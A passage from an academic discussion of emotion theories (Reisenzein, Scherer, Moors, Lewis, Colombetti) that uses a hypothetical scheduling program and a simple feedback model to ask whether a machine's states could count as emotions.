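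He gives each emotion a formula. In the table, *p* is a possible state of affairs, such as Schroiber's winning. The belief in *p* has strength *b*, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The desire for *p* has strength *d*, which is positive if the person wants *p* and negative if she is averse to it.

| Emotion | When it occurs | What its strength depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness that *p* | *b* = 1 and *d* > 0 | *d* |
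| Unhappiness that *p* | *b* = 1 and *d* < 0 | *d* |
| Hope that *p* | 0 < *b* < 1 and *d* > 0 | *b* × *d* |
| Fear that *p* | 0 < *b* < 1 and *d* < 0 | *b* × *d* |
| Surprise that not *p* | *b* falls to 0 from above 0 | earlier *b* |
| Disappointment that not *p* | *b* falls to 0 from above 0, and *d* was positive | earlier *b* × earlier *d* |
| Relief that not *p* | *b* falls to 0 from above 0, and *d* was negative | earlier *b* × earlier *d* |

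Reisenzein leaves the exact functions partly open. The simplest choice is to use the numbers as they stand and drop any minus sign.

Reisenzein and Martin Junge tested some of the formulas in 2006 with a lottery. Participants won or lost sums of different sizes with different probabilities, or narrowly missed winning or losing them, and rated their surprise, disappointment and relief. The ratings supported the predictions even for individual participants. Reisenzein notes that there are still few such studies and that they cover only some emotions. They also don't show that the emotion is a signal separate from belief and desire, because a theorist who counted belief and desire as parts of the emotion could use the same formulas.

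### Two runs of the scheduling program

For late delivery, the scheduling program's likelihood of 0.6 can serve as *b*, and *d* is −0.9 because the program assigns on-time delivery an importance of 0.9. If these numbers count as a belief and a desire, Reisenzein's formula for fear gives 0.54, the value the program recorded. The formula does not include control. The program also assigns on-time delivery a likelihood of 0.4, so it would have a hope of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

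In the first run, the program learns at 11.50 that no other server can send the file, so late delivery is now certain. Fear requires uncertainty, so it falls to 0, while unhappiness rises to 0.9. Disappointment of 0.36 replaces hope of the same strength. Surprise is 0.4, the probability the program had assigned to on-time delivery.

In the second run, an engineer repairs the server and the program confirms that the file has arrived in time. The likelihood of late delivery falls to 0. Relief is 0.54, as strong as the fear it replaces, and surprise is 0.6. Happiness about the delivery is 0.9.

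If the repair reduced the likelihood of late delivery only to 0.1, fear would fall to 0.09, but the theory would predict no relief, because its formula requires the danger to have passed completely. But people are often relieved by partial good news, such as hearing that a lump is probably harmless. Reisenzein says his formulas for relief and disappointment cover only the simple case in which the event does not happen, so this is a gap in the theory rather than a refutation.

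### Whether the comparison is itself an appraisal

Arnold and Lazarus, as Reisenzein reads them, think that to be happy about Schroiber's victory, Mary must also believe that it is good for her or serves her goals. He argues that such an evaluative belief is neither sufficient nor necessary. Most healthy people believe that they are healthy and that this is good for them, but they feel no noticeable joy about it. He thinks this is because their desire for health was satisfied long ago. And if Mary wants Schroiber to win and learns that he has, she can be happy without judging that his victory is good for her.

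The health example is less damaging than it looks, because an appraisal theorist can reply that nothing has happened for the healthy person to appraise. Reisenzein faces a similar problem. By his formula, the calm smoker should be very afraid, since she believes in the danger and very much wants to live. He could answer that the comparators deal only with newly acquired beliefs, and she has known about the danger for years. But then she should have been afraid when she first learned of it. Someone who took the same news calmly from the start would be a counterexample, unless their comparator was not working. Reisenzein allows for this, suggesting that a drug might block it, but like Nussbaum he would need evidence for the failure other than the person's calmness.

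Appraisal theorists can also reply that comparing a new belief with a desire is itself a form of appraisal. Moors's functional definition of appraisal covers such a comparison, whether or not it produces a belief, and a discrepancy between a stimulus and a goal is also central to her later theory. Reisenzein largely concedes the point, and even writes that "emotions are appraisals". He says that the belief-desire comparator has much the same function as Lazarus's appraisal of goal congruence, and the belief-belief comparator much the same function as an appraisal of unexpectedness.

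Reisenzein holds that emotions are the outputs of appraisal. If appraisal is the process of comparing, then on his theory it causes the emotion, and the emotion is the value it produces. This differs from the judgment-identity reading because the value is a signal, which nobody can accept or reject as true. His argument therefore counts against theorists who require an evaluative belief, but not against Moors. He still disagrees with most appraisal theorists about how much the emotional mechanism itself has to compute. On his theory, ordinary reasoning answers questions such as who caused an event, and supplies the beliefs that the comparators then check.

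### Emotions without objects

Mary's happiness seems to be about Schroiber's victory, but the signal does not represent the victory. Reisenzein concludes that the apparent object of an emotion is an illusion. When the comparator produces a signal, it also draws attention to whatever triggered the signal. Mary therefore feels pleasure while thinking about the victory, and her mind may bind the two together much as it binds the colour and shape of an object. He adds that people sometimes feel happy about nothing in particular, while a belief must be about something.

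He also argues that theories which treat the belief and the desire as parts of the emotion have trouble explaining what the emotion is about. In Reisenzein's example, Oscar is sad because he believes he is not invited to a party and wants to be. If both states were parts of his sadness, it would have two contradictory objects, not being invited and being invited, but he is not sad about being invited. Desires also end when people believe they have been fulfilled, but Mary may stay happy all evening. These are good objections to putting the desire inside the emotion. They don't apply to Goldie's view that a feeling can itself be directed at a danger. Reisenzein finds that view attractive in some respects but thinks it is unclear what would make such a feeling correct or incorrect.

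Reisenzein's own explanation is harder to accept when someone receives two pieces of news at once. Suppose Mary learns in the same minute that Schroiber has won and that her daughter is ill. She has a pleasant signal and an unpleasant one, and neither indicates which news caused it. Yet she has no doubt which news pleased her. Her mind must match each signal to the right news, and Reisenzein only sketches how it might do so. If it succeeds, she has a pleasurable thought of the victory, and a critic could say that this thought is her happiness. Reisenzein accepts that such "affectively tinged" thoughts exist and offers them as a partial reconciliation with his opponents.

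### Guilt, anger and fiction

Reisenzein (2015) extends the theory to emotions such as guilt and pity, which seem to involve more than a belief and a desire. He had earlier explained these emotions by what people believe and desire. Pity is unhappiness that something bad has happened to someone else, and guilt is unhappiness at having broken a norm that one wanted to keep. Emotions that differ in this way need not feel different. Reisenzein thinks that pride could be an ordinary feeling of pleasure with a particular kind of cause, just as sunburn is an inflammation of the skin caused by the sun. Many people would say that pride has a feel of its own, and he allows that the thoughts surrounding a feeling may alter how it is experienced.

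Reisenzein has to add to the theory to explain some emotions. If Mary wanted not to do wrong, only the belief that she has done wrong can frustrate that desire, and Reisenzein accepts that this belief is evaluative. For anger, he suggests another comparator that detects when something blocks what a person is trying to do, though he calls the idea speculative. Fiction is difficult for the theory because a filmgoer can pity a character she knows does not exist. *Extending the Computational Belief-Desire Theory of Emotions to Fantasy Emotions* (Reisenzein, 2012) takes up Meinong's answer that such emotions rest on assumptions rather than beliefs. These additions are reasonable, but they make the theory more complex than the two comparators alone.

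Recalcitrant fears such as phobias are a more direct challenge. Reisenzein replies that people with phobias do believe in the danger. He cites a study in which people with a spider phobia, when faced with a spider, rated both the chance of a bite and the harm it would do much higher than other people did. Successful treatment also removes such beliefs. He does not regard this as proof that the beliefs cause the fear, and fear may make a bite seem more likely.

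### What a program would need

On Reisenzein's theory, the scheduling program has at most a precursor of fear. It compares the server failure with its goal, and the number it records matches his formula. But he identifies emotions by their causes and effects, and the entry "fear, 0.54" has no further effects. Looking up the word "fear" in a table doesn't change this, because a comparator does not produce words.

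An engineer could add what is missing. The program would have to compare every new belief with its existing beliefs and goals. If it found a threat to a goal, it would interrupt its other work, move the delivery at risk to the top of the queue and make the signal available to all its other parts. It would also delete beliefs that had proved false and goals it had reached. Reisenzein also thinks that displeasure automatically creates a desire to reduce it, so the signal would have to trigger a temporary goal of lowering it. He notes that in people this second desire does not include the aim of the original one. A badly designed program might therefore reset the signal without sending the file.

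A program with working comparators of this kind would have states that play the functional role Reisenzein assigns to emotions. In *Computational Modeling of Emotion*, Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues (2013) propose to understand an artificial agent's capacity to "have" emotions in this way, as a capacity for internal states that work in the same way as human emotions, or at least similarly. They think such an agent could be aware of its emotions in the sense that it registers when they occur. But they do not claim that artificial agents, at least those that existed when they wrote, have conscious feelings. The seven authors say that the article mostly reflects a majority view among them.

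The functional role does not seem to guarantee feeling. Reisenzein explains why emotions feel like something by comparing them to sensations, which have a felt quality by their nature. This comparison is reasonable for signals in a human brain, since people report the feelings. A number in a program can also vary in intensity and lack internal structure, but that is no reason to think the program feels it. He also suggests that conscious feelings serve to make information available throughout the mind. Even if he is right, something else might do the same without being felt.

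Reisenzein holds that human emotions represent changes in beliefs and desires because they evolved to carry that information. The program's signals would get their function from a designer, so Reisenzein would also have to say whether a designed function is enough for them to represent such changes. If it is, he could call the rebuilt program afraid without deciding whether it feels anything, because his definition allows for unconscious emotions. Greenspan, Goldie and Helm could not do this, because they treat feeling as essential to fear.

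## Scherer and Moors: emotion as an episode with several components

Klaus Scherer uses "emotion" for a whole causal chain, whereas Reisenzein uses it for one link, the signal that a belief and a desire produce. Scherer's component process model dates from 1982, and his 2005 paper *What are emotions?* defines an emotion as "an episode of interrelated, synchronized changes" in all or most of an organism's five subsystems, in response to its evaluation of an event as relevant to its major concerns. Each subsystem corresponds to one component of emotion. Appraisal evaluates events, bodily responses regulate the system, and action tendencies prepare and direct action. Expression shows others how the individual is reacting and what she is likely to do, and feeling monitors all of this. Scherer thinks William James started a century of confusion by asking what an emotion is when he meant to ask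 what a feeling is.

### Four checks in order

Grandjean, Sander and Scherer (2008), in *Conscious emotional experience emerges as a function of multilevel, appraisal-driven response synchronization*, divide appraisal into four groups of checks that occur in sequence. For example, a woman at a party might overhear two friends calling her unreliable. The bodily changes in this example only illustrate the kind of effect Scherer has in mind.

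1. Relevance: does the event affect her or the people close to her? She catches her own name. She stops listening to the man in front of her, raises her eyebrows and holds still.
2. Implications: what does the event mean for her well-being and her goals? Friends she counted on think badly of her. Her brow lowers and her muscles tighten.
3. Coping potential: how well can she deal with the consequences or adjust to them? If she thinks she can have it out with her friends, she tenses further and is ready to walk over. If she thinks nothing would help, her shoulders drop and she wants to go home.
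4. Normative significance: what does the event mean for her view of herself and for social norms? If she judges that friends should not talk like this, she becomes readier to confront them. If she remembers that she has let both of them down lately, she looks at the floor.

Each check changes the other components before the next check is complete. Moors and colleagues call this immediate efference. By the time the woman considers what she can do, she is already frowning and tense, so the third check modifies a reaction already under way. Her final state therefore depends on the whole history of the evaluation. The checks also affect the mental processes that supply them with information. Once she has found the remark relevant, she listens harder and recalls earlier slights, which influence how she interprets it.

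If her friends turn out to be discussing a character in a film, the reaction may end after the second check. She will have raised her eyebrows, frowned and tensed without having anything as definite as anger. Sander, Grandjean and Scherer (2018), in *An Appraisal-Driven Componential Approach to the Emotional Brain*, suggest that single appraisals produce small changes like these, such as a startle, which may or may not become part of a larger emotion.

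The checks need not be conscious. Grandjean and colleagues describe three levels at which they can run: largely inborn pattern-matching, learned associations and conscious reasoning. The fixed order is more contentious. Scherer allows the mind to work on several appraisal variables at once but holds that it reaches preliminary results one after another, which other appraisal theorists still find too restrictive.

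In this model, feeling integrates the changes in all the other components. Grandjean and colleagues distinguish three things that people often confuse. The first is the brain's representation of the changes as they happen, much of which stays unconscious. The second is the part that becomes conscious, which is what people usually mean by a feeling. The third is what the woman could tell someone about her feeling, which differs from the feeling because words leave out some of the experience and add associations of their own. Calling it "anger" or "hurt" is an optional last step. The scheduling program reverses this order, since it looks up the word "fear" before any other component has changed.

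### Why synchronization marks an emotion

In an interview with Scarantino (2015), *The Component Process Model of Emotion, and the Power of Coincidences*, Scherer explains synchronization by what emotions evolved to do. An animal with only reflexes and simple learning responds in much the same way whenever it meets a certain stimulus. Scherer thinks that this became too rigid as environments and social groups grew more complex, and that emotions put an evaluation between stimulus and response without slowing the response much. An animal that sees a predator may have to prepare to fight, flee and freeze, and to switch between them as the predator moves. This takes most of the animal's resources, which have to work together. For example, the heart has to supply the legs with the blood they need to run.

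Outside emotional episodes, the subsystems work largely independently. A man can digest his lunch, walk home and plan a holiday without any of these affecting the others much. During an emotional episode, appraisal briefly coordinates the subsystems. They then return to working independently, because each has other functions and the body could not sustain the coordinated effort for long.

Scherer also uses synchronization to distinguish emotions from other states that people call emotional. He rates it as very low in preferences and attitudes, low in moods, and very high in emotions that help people adapt to events, such as fear. He suggests classing love as an attitude. A woman may love her brother for forty years, including long stretches when that love has no effect on her heart rate or muscles, but news that he is in hospital can set off an episode of fear at once.

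Scherer proposed these ratings rather than measuring them. He said in Scarantino's interview that researchers still lacked the mathematical and statistical tools to determine how closely the subsystems are synchronized. He thinks they need these tools to find the threshold at which an emotional episode begins.

Even a perfect measure of synchronization would not be enough to identify emotions. During a routine training session, a sprinter's attention, heart, breathing and muscles are closely coordinated, and she feels the effort, but she need not be having an emotion. Scherer can exclude this case because the coordination does not result from appraising an event as relevant to a major concern. But then he is relying on the cause of the synchronization as well as its degree, so appraisal is part of what makes an episode emotional.

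### Moors: no stored "fear" or "anger"

Moors reads Lazarus as saying that appraisal values form a pattern, the pattern determines an emotion such as anger, and the emotion activates the other components. In her articles of 2013 and 2014, she sets out the alternative she shares with Scherer, in which each appraisal value shapes part of the other components and these parts together form the emotion. The muscles of the woman at the party can tighten without anything in her first registering that the occasion calls for anger. A traffic jam forms in a similar way, when each driver brakes because the car in front has slowed down, without anyone giving an instruction to form a jam.

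Moors describes three ways in which appraisal values might act on the other components:

- Each value affects a single feature of the action tendency, and that feature then affects one part of the bodily response and one part of the action.
- The values together select a complete action tendency, such as attacking, and the body prepares to carry it out.
- Some values produce a very general tendency, which others make more specific. Because the remark is incongruent with the woman's goals, she tends to want to undo the harm. If her control is high, this becomes a tendency to dominate her friends.

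The differences could matter in an experiment. If someone made the woman feel more in control, some aspects of her reaction should change under the first proposal, whereas under the second she might switch from leaving to attacking.

All three proposals avoid a difficulty in Lazarus's account, which seemed to require fear to set the heart racing before the fear was complete. They also change what a theory of emotion has to explain, from what causes anger to what causes people to attack, freeze or avoid something. Moors thinks researchers can ultimately study these causes without considering whether the response is emotional. Under these proposals, "He ran because he was afraid" means that he ran as part of an episode that people call fear, which is not a cause separate from his appraisals and his readiness to run.

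Moors accepts that personality and culture can alter the links between appraisal and the other components, which makes the theory more flexible. Two guests might appraise the same remark identically, but only the one with a lower threshold for confrontation would go over to argue. This fits awkwardly with the claim in her article with Ellsworth, Scherer and Frijda that the same appraisals generally lead to the same emotions. A critic could also object that the theory's defenders can explain away any failed prediction by assuming a different threshold.

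Moors concedes that the general claims of appraisal theory are hard to refute, and recommends testing specific ones, such as the claim that goal incongruence activates the muscle that draws the eyebrows together. She is also strict about adding new appraisal variables. Status, for instance, affects whether a person behaves aggressively. If it does so only by giving the person more control, Moors would not add it, because control is already an appraisal variable.

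### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Lazarus called appraisal necessary and sufficient for emotion, and Moors denies both. She thinks it is not necessary because other things may be able to produce the same components. Her examples are direct brain stimulation and imitation, as when someone starts laughing because everyone around him is laughing. It is not sufficient because appraising an event as irrelevant to one's goals produces no emotional components.

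The argument against sufficiency is weaker than it looks, because Lazarus thought that only certain patterns of appraisal result in an emotion, such as seeing a remark as a demeaning offence. An appraisal of irrelevance is not one of them. Moors's claim that people differ in their thresholds for action is a better objection. If she is right, even the full pattern for anger may leave a placid person with no urge to retaliate.

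Moors's denial that appraisal is necessary for emotion is harder to combine with Scherer's definition, on which an emotion is a response to an evaluation. On that definition, a patient whose racing heart and dread came from an electrode, without any appraisal, would not be having an emotion. Scherer can soften this, because he counts sudden changes inside the body as events that a person can appraise. The patient might notice her racing heart, take it as a sign of danger and so become afraid. But the emotion would then begin with her appraisal rather than with the current.

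Such cases are less of a problem for Moors because she has no sharp definition of emotion. She lists three criteria: how relevant the event is to a central concern, how far the action tendency takes priority over other goals, and how strongly the components synchronize. All three are matters of degree, so they show only that one episode is more emotional than another, and any threshold for counting an episode as an emotion is partly a choice.

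The criteria can also give conflicting results. A man who leaps up to escape a wasp drops everything else, and his whole body responds, but little of importance to him is at stake. Later he reads that his firm is closing, which threatens almost everything he has worked for, yet he may finish his coffee and go on with his day. The wasp episode is more emotional by priority and synchronization, but the closure is more emotional by relevance. Theorists have not agreed on the criteria or on how much weight each should have, so neither answer is simply correct.

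### What "appraisal causes emotion" means here

An appraisal that is part of an emotion can cause only the other parts. Moors and colleagues explain that when appraisal theorists say appraisal causes emotions, they mean that it determines the strength and kind of a person's action tendencies, bodily responses, behaviour and feelings. They add that few appraisal theorists consider appraisal a necessary cause.

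This claim is more modest than the slogan suggests, but it could still be false. The sound of her friends' laughter might directly make the woman tense, while her judgment about their friendship arises alongside the tension without influencing it. Her appraisal would then be a component of the episode that influenced none of the others. Scherer and Moors deny that this normally happens, although both also expect the other components to influence appraisal.

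Feeling is a special case among the components because appraisal can cause some of its content and supply some of the rest. The woman's judgment makes her tense, and she feels the tension. But part of the judgment may also become conscious, and Moors and colleagues hold that it then belongs to the content of her feeling. Her hurt is partly an awareness of what her friends think of her.

Sander and colleagues argue that an appraisal can set off an emotional episode and still be part of it, because elicitation is the first step of an emotion. They compare elicitation to encoding, the process by which the brain first stores an experience. Encoding comes before remembering, but psychologists count both as memory.

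The comparison shows that their usage is reasonable, but it would not persuade anyone who preferred another. "Memory" can also mean a man's recollection of his wedding thirty years later, and the encoding caused that recollection without being part of it. "Emotion" can likewise mean a state or a whole episode. Scherer has good scientific reasons for studying the episode as a unit, but a causal theorist can still use the word for the state.

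### Adding components to the scheduling program

On the componential reading, the scheduling program is not afraid, because it has at most one component, appraisal, and nothing to synchronize it with. An engineer could give it counterparts of the other four components. Scherer (2010), in *Theoretical approaches to the study of emotion in humans and machines*, argues that a virtual agent able to display human-like emotions needs a dynamic, recursive and emergent model of emotion. If the program's emotion is to emerge from its components, the engineer can delete the table containing the word "fear" and let the appraisal values act directly on the rest of the program.

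She first changes how the program sets priorities, so that the product of importance and likelihood, 0.54, determines the delivery's place in the queue. The delivery moves ahead of a routine backup but stays behind a security update with a priority of 0.7. The program cannot send the file yet, so this resembles a readiness to act more than an action. By Moors's criteria, the program has become somewhat more emotional, because it has a second component and its new tendency takes priority over some of its other goals. Its score for relevance does not change, because delivery was already its most important goal. It is doubtful whether a number that a designer typed in can express a concern at all, and none of the later additions affects that doubt. The program still does not meet Scherer's definition, because two components out of five are not "all or most" and the only coordination is between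 the appraisal and the queue.

Next she lets the same value control the program's use of resources. The program takes memory and processor time from other jobs and uses them to search for another server. This regulates the system, which is the function Scherer gives to bodily responses. If function is enough, the program now has three of the five components, which is just enough for "most". But Scherer also names the nervous and hormonal systems as the physical basis of this component, and Moors and colleagues describe it as physiological. If they mean this as a requirement, the program still has only two components.

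The three parts can be more or less synchronized. Suppose a partial repair cuts the likelihood of late delivery to 0.1, so that the product falls to 0.09. In a well-synchronized program, the delivery quickly loses its place in the queue and the extra memory goes back to the other jobs. If the memory stays tied up for an hour, the parts are less synchronized and the episode is less emotional by both theorists' standards.

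The third addition is a signal. When control is low, the program warns its operators and the other programs on the network that the delivery is at risk and that the program is about to claim a shared connection. The signal corresponds to expression because it communicates both a reaction and an intention. Judged by function, the program now has four of Scherer's five components, all responding together to one appraisal, and it comes close to satisfying his 2005 definition. The gain is smaller by Moors's criteria, because the signal adds one more component to synchronize but doesn't make the delivery more relevant or raise its priority.

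Finally, the engineer adds a monitor that combines the appraisal values, the state of the queue, resource use and the signals sent into one constantly updated record. The program uses this record to regulate itself, for example by releasing memory when too many other jobs begin to fail. The program now performs every function on Scherer's list and has a counterpart to the representation that, according to Grandjean and colleagues, integrates the changes in the other components. But they reserve "feelings" mainly for the conscious part of that representation, and nothing the engineer has added gives any reason to think that any part of the program's record is conscious.

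Scherer's definitions lead to different conclusions about the finished program. His 2005 definition requires changes in all or most of the subsystems, so a program without feeling might still qualify if its memory and messages can stand in for a body and a face. The working definition he later proposed with the philosopher Kevin Mulligan, and quotes in Scarantino's interview, requires bodily changes that the individual feels, so the program has no emotion unless it feels something. Moors's criteria do not require a full set of components, so she could call the finished program more emotional than the original even if it feels nothing. Whether it is emotional enough to count as fear depends on where someone puts the threshold.

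## Whether feedback removes the distinction between cause and part

The woman who overheard her friends at the party may feel her face grow hot, take this as a sign of how badly they have hurt her, and judge the conversation crueller than she did at first. This is an example of recursion, in which changes in other components of emotion lead to further appraisal. Scherer and Moors think appraisal first affects action tendencies, bodily responses and expression, and that changes in these later affect appraisal and start another round.

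After a few rounds, the woman's judgment and her arousal each depend on the other. Some theorists conclude only that appraisal and arousal influence each other, while others conclude that the two were never separate. Many studies of emotion cannot help decide between these views because they do not follow people over time. For instance, Meuleman, Moors and colleagues (2018) analysed what people in 27 countries understand by 24 emotion words in *Interaction and threshold effects of appraisal on componential patterns of emotion*. They acknowledge that such data cannot test feedback between components.

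### Lewis's angry driver

The developmental psychologist Marc Lewis (2005) complained that most appraisal theories describe only how evaluation leads to emotion, although many experiments had shown that emotions also affect attention, memory and judgment. He turned to dynamic systems theory, which studies how a system's present state and activity shape its next state. In some of these systems, the parts interact to form an orderly pattern without anything directing them.

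Lewis's example is a driver called Mr Smart, who has to brake suddenly behind a slower car in the fast lane. His anger develops in three phases:

1. Trigger: a small event upsets a settled state. Having to brake frustrates Mr Smart and gives him a fright. He was already irritated by the traffic, so it doesn't take much.
2. Self-amplification: positive feedback makes a change increase itself. Anger fixes Mr Smart's attention on the car in front. He notices that it is red and looks expensive, decides that the driver is a show-off, and becomes angrier.
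3. Self-stabilization: negative feedback, in which a change has effects that counteract it, becomes dominant. Anger and blame settle into a steady state for a minute or two while Mr Smart plans to pass on the right.

Then the other driver glances over his shoulder. Mr Smart takes this as a taunt, which acts as a new trigger, and he now also feels humiliated. Lewis estimates from recordings of the brain's electrical activity that an interpretation needs at least 0.6 to 0.8 seconds to settle.

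On this account, Mr Smart's judgment that the other driver was his enemy formed together with his anger rather than before it, and Lewis calls the result an emotional interpretation. He also argues that many of the same brain structures contribute to appraisal and emotion, and concludes that cognition and emotion were never two distinct systems. The overlap alone does not establish this, because the same structure can contribute to different activities, as the mouth does to eating and speaking.

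In his reply to other researchers' commentaries on the article, Lewis reports general agreement that "nonlinear causal processes" are fundamental to emotion, meaning that causes run in loops and can have disproportionate effects. The commentators disagreed more about the rest of the model. Frijda welcomed the idea that appraisals and responses shape each other, but said there was still no evidence that appraisals stabilize as Lewis described. He was also surprised that Lewis questioned the division between appraisal and response, yet assigned evaluating an object and acting on it to different brain circuits. Sander and Scherer objected that the model did not specify when an emotion begins or ends. They wanted to break the mixture of appraisal and emotion down into its parts.

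The psychologist Charles Carver suggested a simpler explanation, in which anger grows because the obstruction continues, and it ends when the driver does something about it. Lewis replied that people often cannot remove the obstacle or give up the goal, and so remain angry. He is right, but this shows only that anger can last, not that feedback sustains it. The neuroscientist Panksepp (2005) called dynamic systems approaches "a compelling metaphor" that raised more difficult empirical questions than it answered.

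### A model with two numbers

Lewis presented his model without equations, but a very simple pair is enough to show what feedback does to the relation between cause and part. Let *a* be how threatening a person appraises an event to be, and *r* her bodily arousal. Both start at zero. In each round, her appraisal changes first and her arousal follows:

- *a* becomes 0.4 + 0.5*r*, where *r* is her arousal from the previous round.
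- *r* becomes 0.8*a*, where *a* is her new appraisal.

The event itself contributes 0.4 to the appraisal, and her arousal adds the rest.

| Round | Appraised threat *a* | Arousal *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.448 |
| 3 | 0.624 | 0.499 |
| 4 | 0.650 | 0.520 |
| 5 | 0.660 | 0.528 |
| Settled | 0.667 | 0.533 |

The numbers stop changing when *a* = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8*a*, which gives *a* = 2/3 and *r* = 0.8*a* ≈ 0.53.

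Replacing 0.5 with zero removes the feedback from arousal to appraisal. Then *a* stays at 0.40 and *r* at 0.32. Feedback therefore accounts for 40 per cent of the threat the person eventually sees, although the event has not changed.

The model is much simpler than Lewis's. It levels off because each change is only 0.4 times the previous one, not because negative feedback takes over. If arousal affected appraisal three times as strongly, each change would be 1.2 times the previous one, and both numbers would grow until something else stopped them. The model also has only one settled state, whereas Lewis thinks the same trigger can lead to several interpretations. If the event stopped contributing its 0.4, both numbers would fade to zero, so the model cannot explain anger that continues long after the provocation has ended.

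### What the loop establishes

The modest conclusion is that appraisal at one moment causes arousal at the next, which then influences a later appraisal, while all of these states belong to one emotional episode. This fits the model well, since the appraisal of 0.400 causes the arousal of 0.320, which adds 0.160 to the next appraisal. Saying that appraisal causes arousal and arousal causes appraisal is not circular, because the two appraisals occur at different times and no state causes itself.

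Lewis also believes in "circular causality", in which the parts produce a whole that in turn controls the parts. Mr Smart's view of the other driver as an enemy would then hold his anger and attention in place while they sustain that view. Bram Bakker objected in his commentary that the whole is simply the parts interacting, so it cannot also act on them. A car's engine and axles turn its wheels, and the car as a whole adds nothing to what they do. Bakker pointed out that equations for such a system need variables only for the parts. In the model above, the equation for *a* includes *r* but works without a term for the whole episode.

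Ellsworth, by contrast, says the question of cause does not make sense to her, because recursion means that the components keep influencing one another. She compares emotional experience to a river rather than a collection of separate pools. She treats any change in appraisal as an emotional change, so for her even noticing something new is an emotional experience, though it may end at once if the new thing turns out not to matter.

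The table fits her view that where an emotion begins is a matter of terminology. One reader might say the person's fear starts with the first appraisal and another that it starts in the third round, when *a* passes 0.6, but both would be using the same numbers. Whether arousal affects appraisal by 0.5 or not at all is more than a matter of terminology, because it determines how threatened the person ends up feeling.

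Ellsworth's claim that a change in appraisal is an emotional change is also compatible with one part of an emotional episode causing changes in another. If the cellist in a string quartet speeds up, the quartet's performance changes immediately because her playing is part of it, but the other three players still have to hear her and respond. Similarly, a new appraisal can immediately change the episode it belongs to and still take time to affect the heart.

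### Whether arousal is part of the appraisal

The strong conclusion is that no separable appraisal exists, so appraisal cannot cause the rest of the emotion. Colombetti and Thompson come close to this in *Enacting emotional interpretations with feeling*, their commentary on Lewis. Lewis begins by treating feeling and arousal as parts of emotion but not of appraisal, and planning as part of appraisal but not of emotion. They suspect that no such division is possible, because everything that makes up an appraisal also helps make up the emotion, and vice versa.

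Scherer could accept that everything in an appraisal is also in the emotion, since he counts appraisal as part of emotion. The reverse claim, that everything in an emotion is also part of the appraisal, is much stronger because it implies that a frightened person's racing heart helps to evaluate the danger. This would bring appraisal and emotion as close together as the judgment-identity reading does, but it would do so by including the body in the evaluation, whereas that reading leaves the body out of the emotion.

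In *The Feeling Body*, Colombetti and Thompson (2008) trace the usual division between cognition and the body to the 1960s and 1970s, when emotion theorists concentrated on cognition and saw bodily events largely as its by-products. In *Enactive appraisal*, Colombetti (2007) argues that appraisal consists of arousal and action, and that separating them misdescribes how people experience the start of an emotion. She works in the enactive tradition, which holds that an organism makes sense of its surroundings through its own activity. In *The Enactive Approach To Emotions*, she says that appraisal is not entirely in the head, because it involves the whole organism in its situation.

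Her description of the experience is plausible. A woman who hears footsteps behind her on a dark street seems to feel the danger in her tense shoulders and quickened step, rather than first judging that she is in danger and then noticing her body react. But, as with Nussbaum's grief, one state could follow the other too quickly for her to notice, so her experience does not show that her tension is part of the appraisal.

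The feedback does not show that arousal is part of appraisal either, and inferring this from the loop alone would be the coupling-constitution fallacy. If someone used "appraisal" for both columns of the table, arousal would be part of appraisal, but every number would stay the same. Colombetti and Thompson themselves note that Lewis's dynamic approach is consistent with Scherer's view of appraisal as one component among several.

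The model also does not prove that appraisal and arousal are separable in people. In the model, a drug that held *r* at zero would leave *a* at 0.40, but only because the equations assume the two are distinct. If a real drug kept a violinist's heart slow before a concert and she still judged the audience to be hostile, this would be some evidence that her appraisal did not need a racing heart. Colombetti could reply that the rest of the violinist's body was still taking part in the appraisal.

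To reach the strong conclusion, a theorist has to explain what evaluating an event involves and show that bodily arousal carries out part of the evaluation rather than only influencing it. A child who adds four and three on her fingers uses them to keep track of the numbers, so there is a good case for calling the fingers part of her calculation. If she taps her foot to concentrate, the tapping may improve the calculation without being part of it.

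The Brains Blog's *Embodied Action-Oriented Emotions* suggests that rising blood pressure, tensed muscles and a grim face help make an angry person see something as an offence to be fought. The body would then contribute to what the anger is about as well as how strong it is.

This is most convincing for the appraisal of control. Frijda observed in his commentary that people's sense of whether they can cope often comes from what they are already doing, not from an earlier judgment. For example, a shy man may not realize he can stand up to his landlord until he hears himself raising his voice. His readiness to argue may be his only indication of how much control he has, and it could reasonably count as part of his appraisal.

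It is harder to see how his pulse could help him judge who broke the boiler. Even if arousal is part of some appraisals, other parts of the evaluation could still be distinct from arousal and affect it, so the strong conclusion does not follow. Feedback supports the modest conclusion. The strong one might still be true, but it needs a theory of evaluation in which the body does far more than influence the result.

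### Programs, thermostats and loudspeakers

The original scheduling program has no feedback, because it makes no use of its record. Changing the word "fear" to "joy" in the record would not affect anything the program did afterwards.

The extended version, which takes memory from other jobs to look for another server, could have feedback, because its reaction to one appraisal could alter the next. Suppose the search slows the preparation of the file, and the program then raises its estimate of the likelihood of late delivery from 0.6 to 0.7. Its next appraisal is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so it takes more memory. If it finds a server instead, it lowers the estimate and releases the memory.

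This difference is important because the extended program's appraisals affect one another, and an engineer who blocked its reactions would also change how it evaluated the failure. On the componential reading, the extended program resembles an emotional episode more closely than a program that only prints a label does.

But a thermostat also has feedback. It turns on the heating when a room gets cold and turns the heating off once the room is warm. Each reading depends partly on the effects of earlier ones, yet there is no reason to think the thermostat is afraid of the cold.

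Lewis's model also requires a phase of amplification, which a thermostat lacks because it has only negative feedback. A microphone placed too close to its loudspeaker does produce amplification. A cough comes out of the loudspeaker, the microphone picks it up, and the sound gets louder until the amplifier reaches its limit and holds a steady howl. The howl has a trigger, amplifies itself and stabilizes, but nothing in the loop evaluates the cough against a concern.

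Jin (2026), in *Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops*, adds a requirement. The mechanisms that keep a body's internal conditions steady have a target and ways of reaching it, but Jin points out that they cannot learn entirely new actions. In Jin's theory, emotions are patterns that a mind recognizes in its own efforts to close the gap between a goal and an outcome. Jin illustrates this with Soar, a program that models human thinking. Jin counts Soar's detection that it cannot select its next action as surprise, its search for a new action as nervousness, and its storing of a successful solution as relief. According to Jin, Soar lacks only a module that recognizes these patterns.

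Jin's requirement excludes the thermostat and gives feedback a more interesting role. But Jin only proposes which operations match which emotions, without testing the matches. A person can also search for a new action calmly, as when she tries another route to work for a change, so a search is not enough for nervousness.

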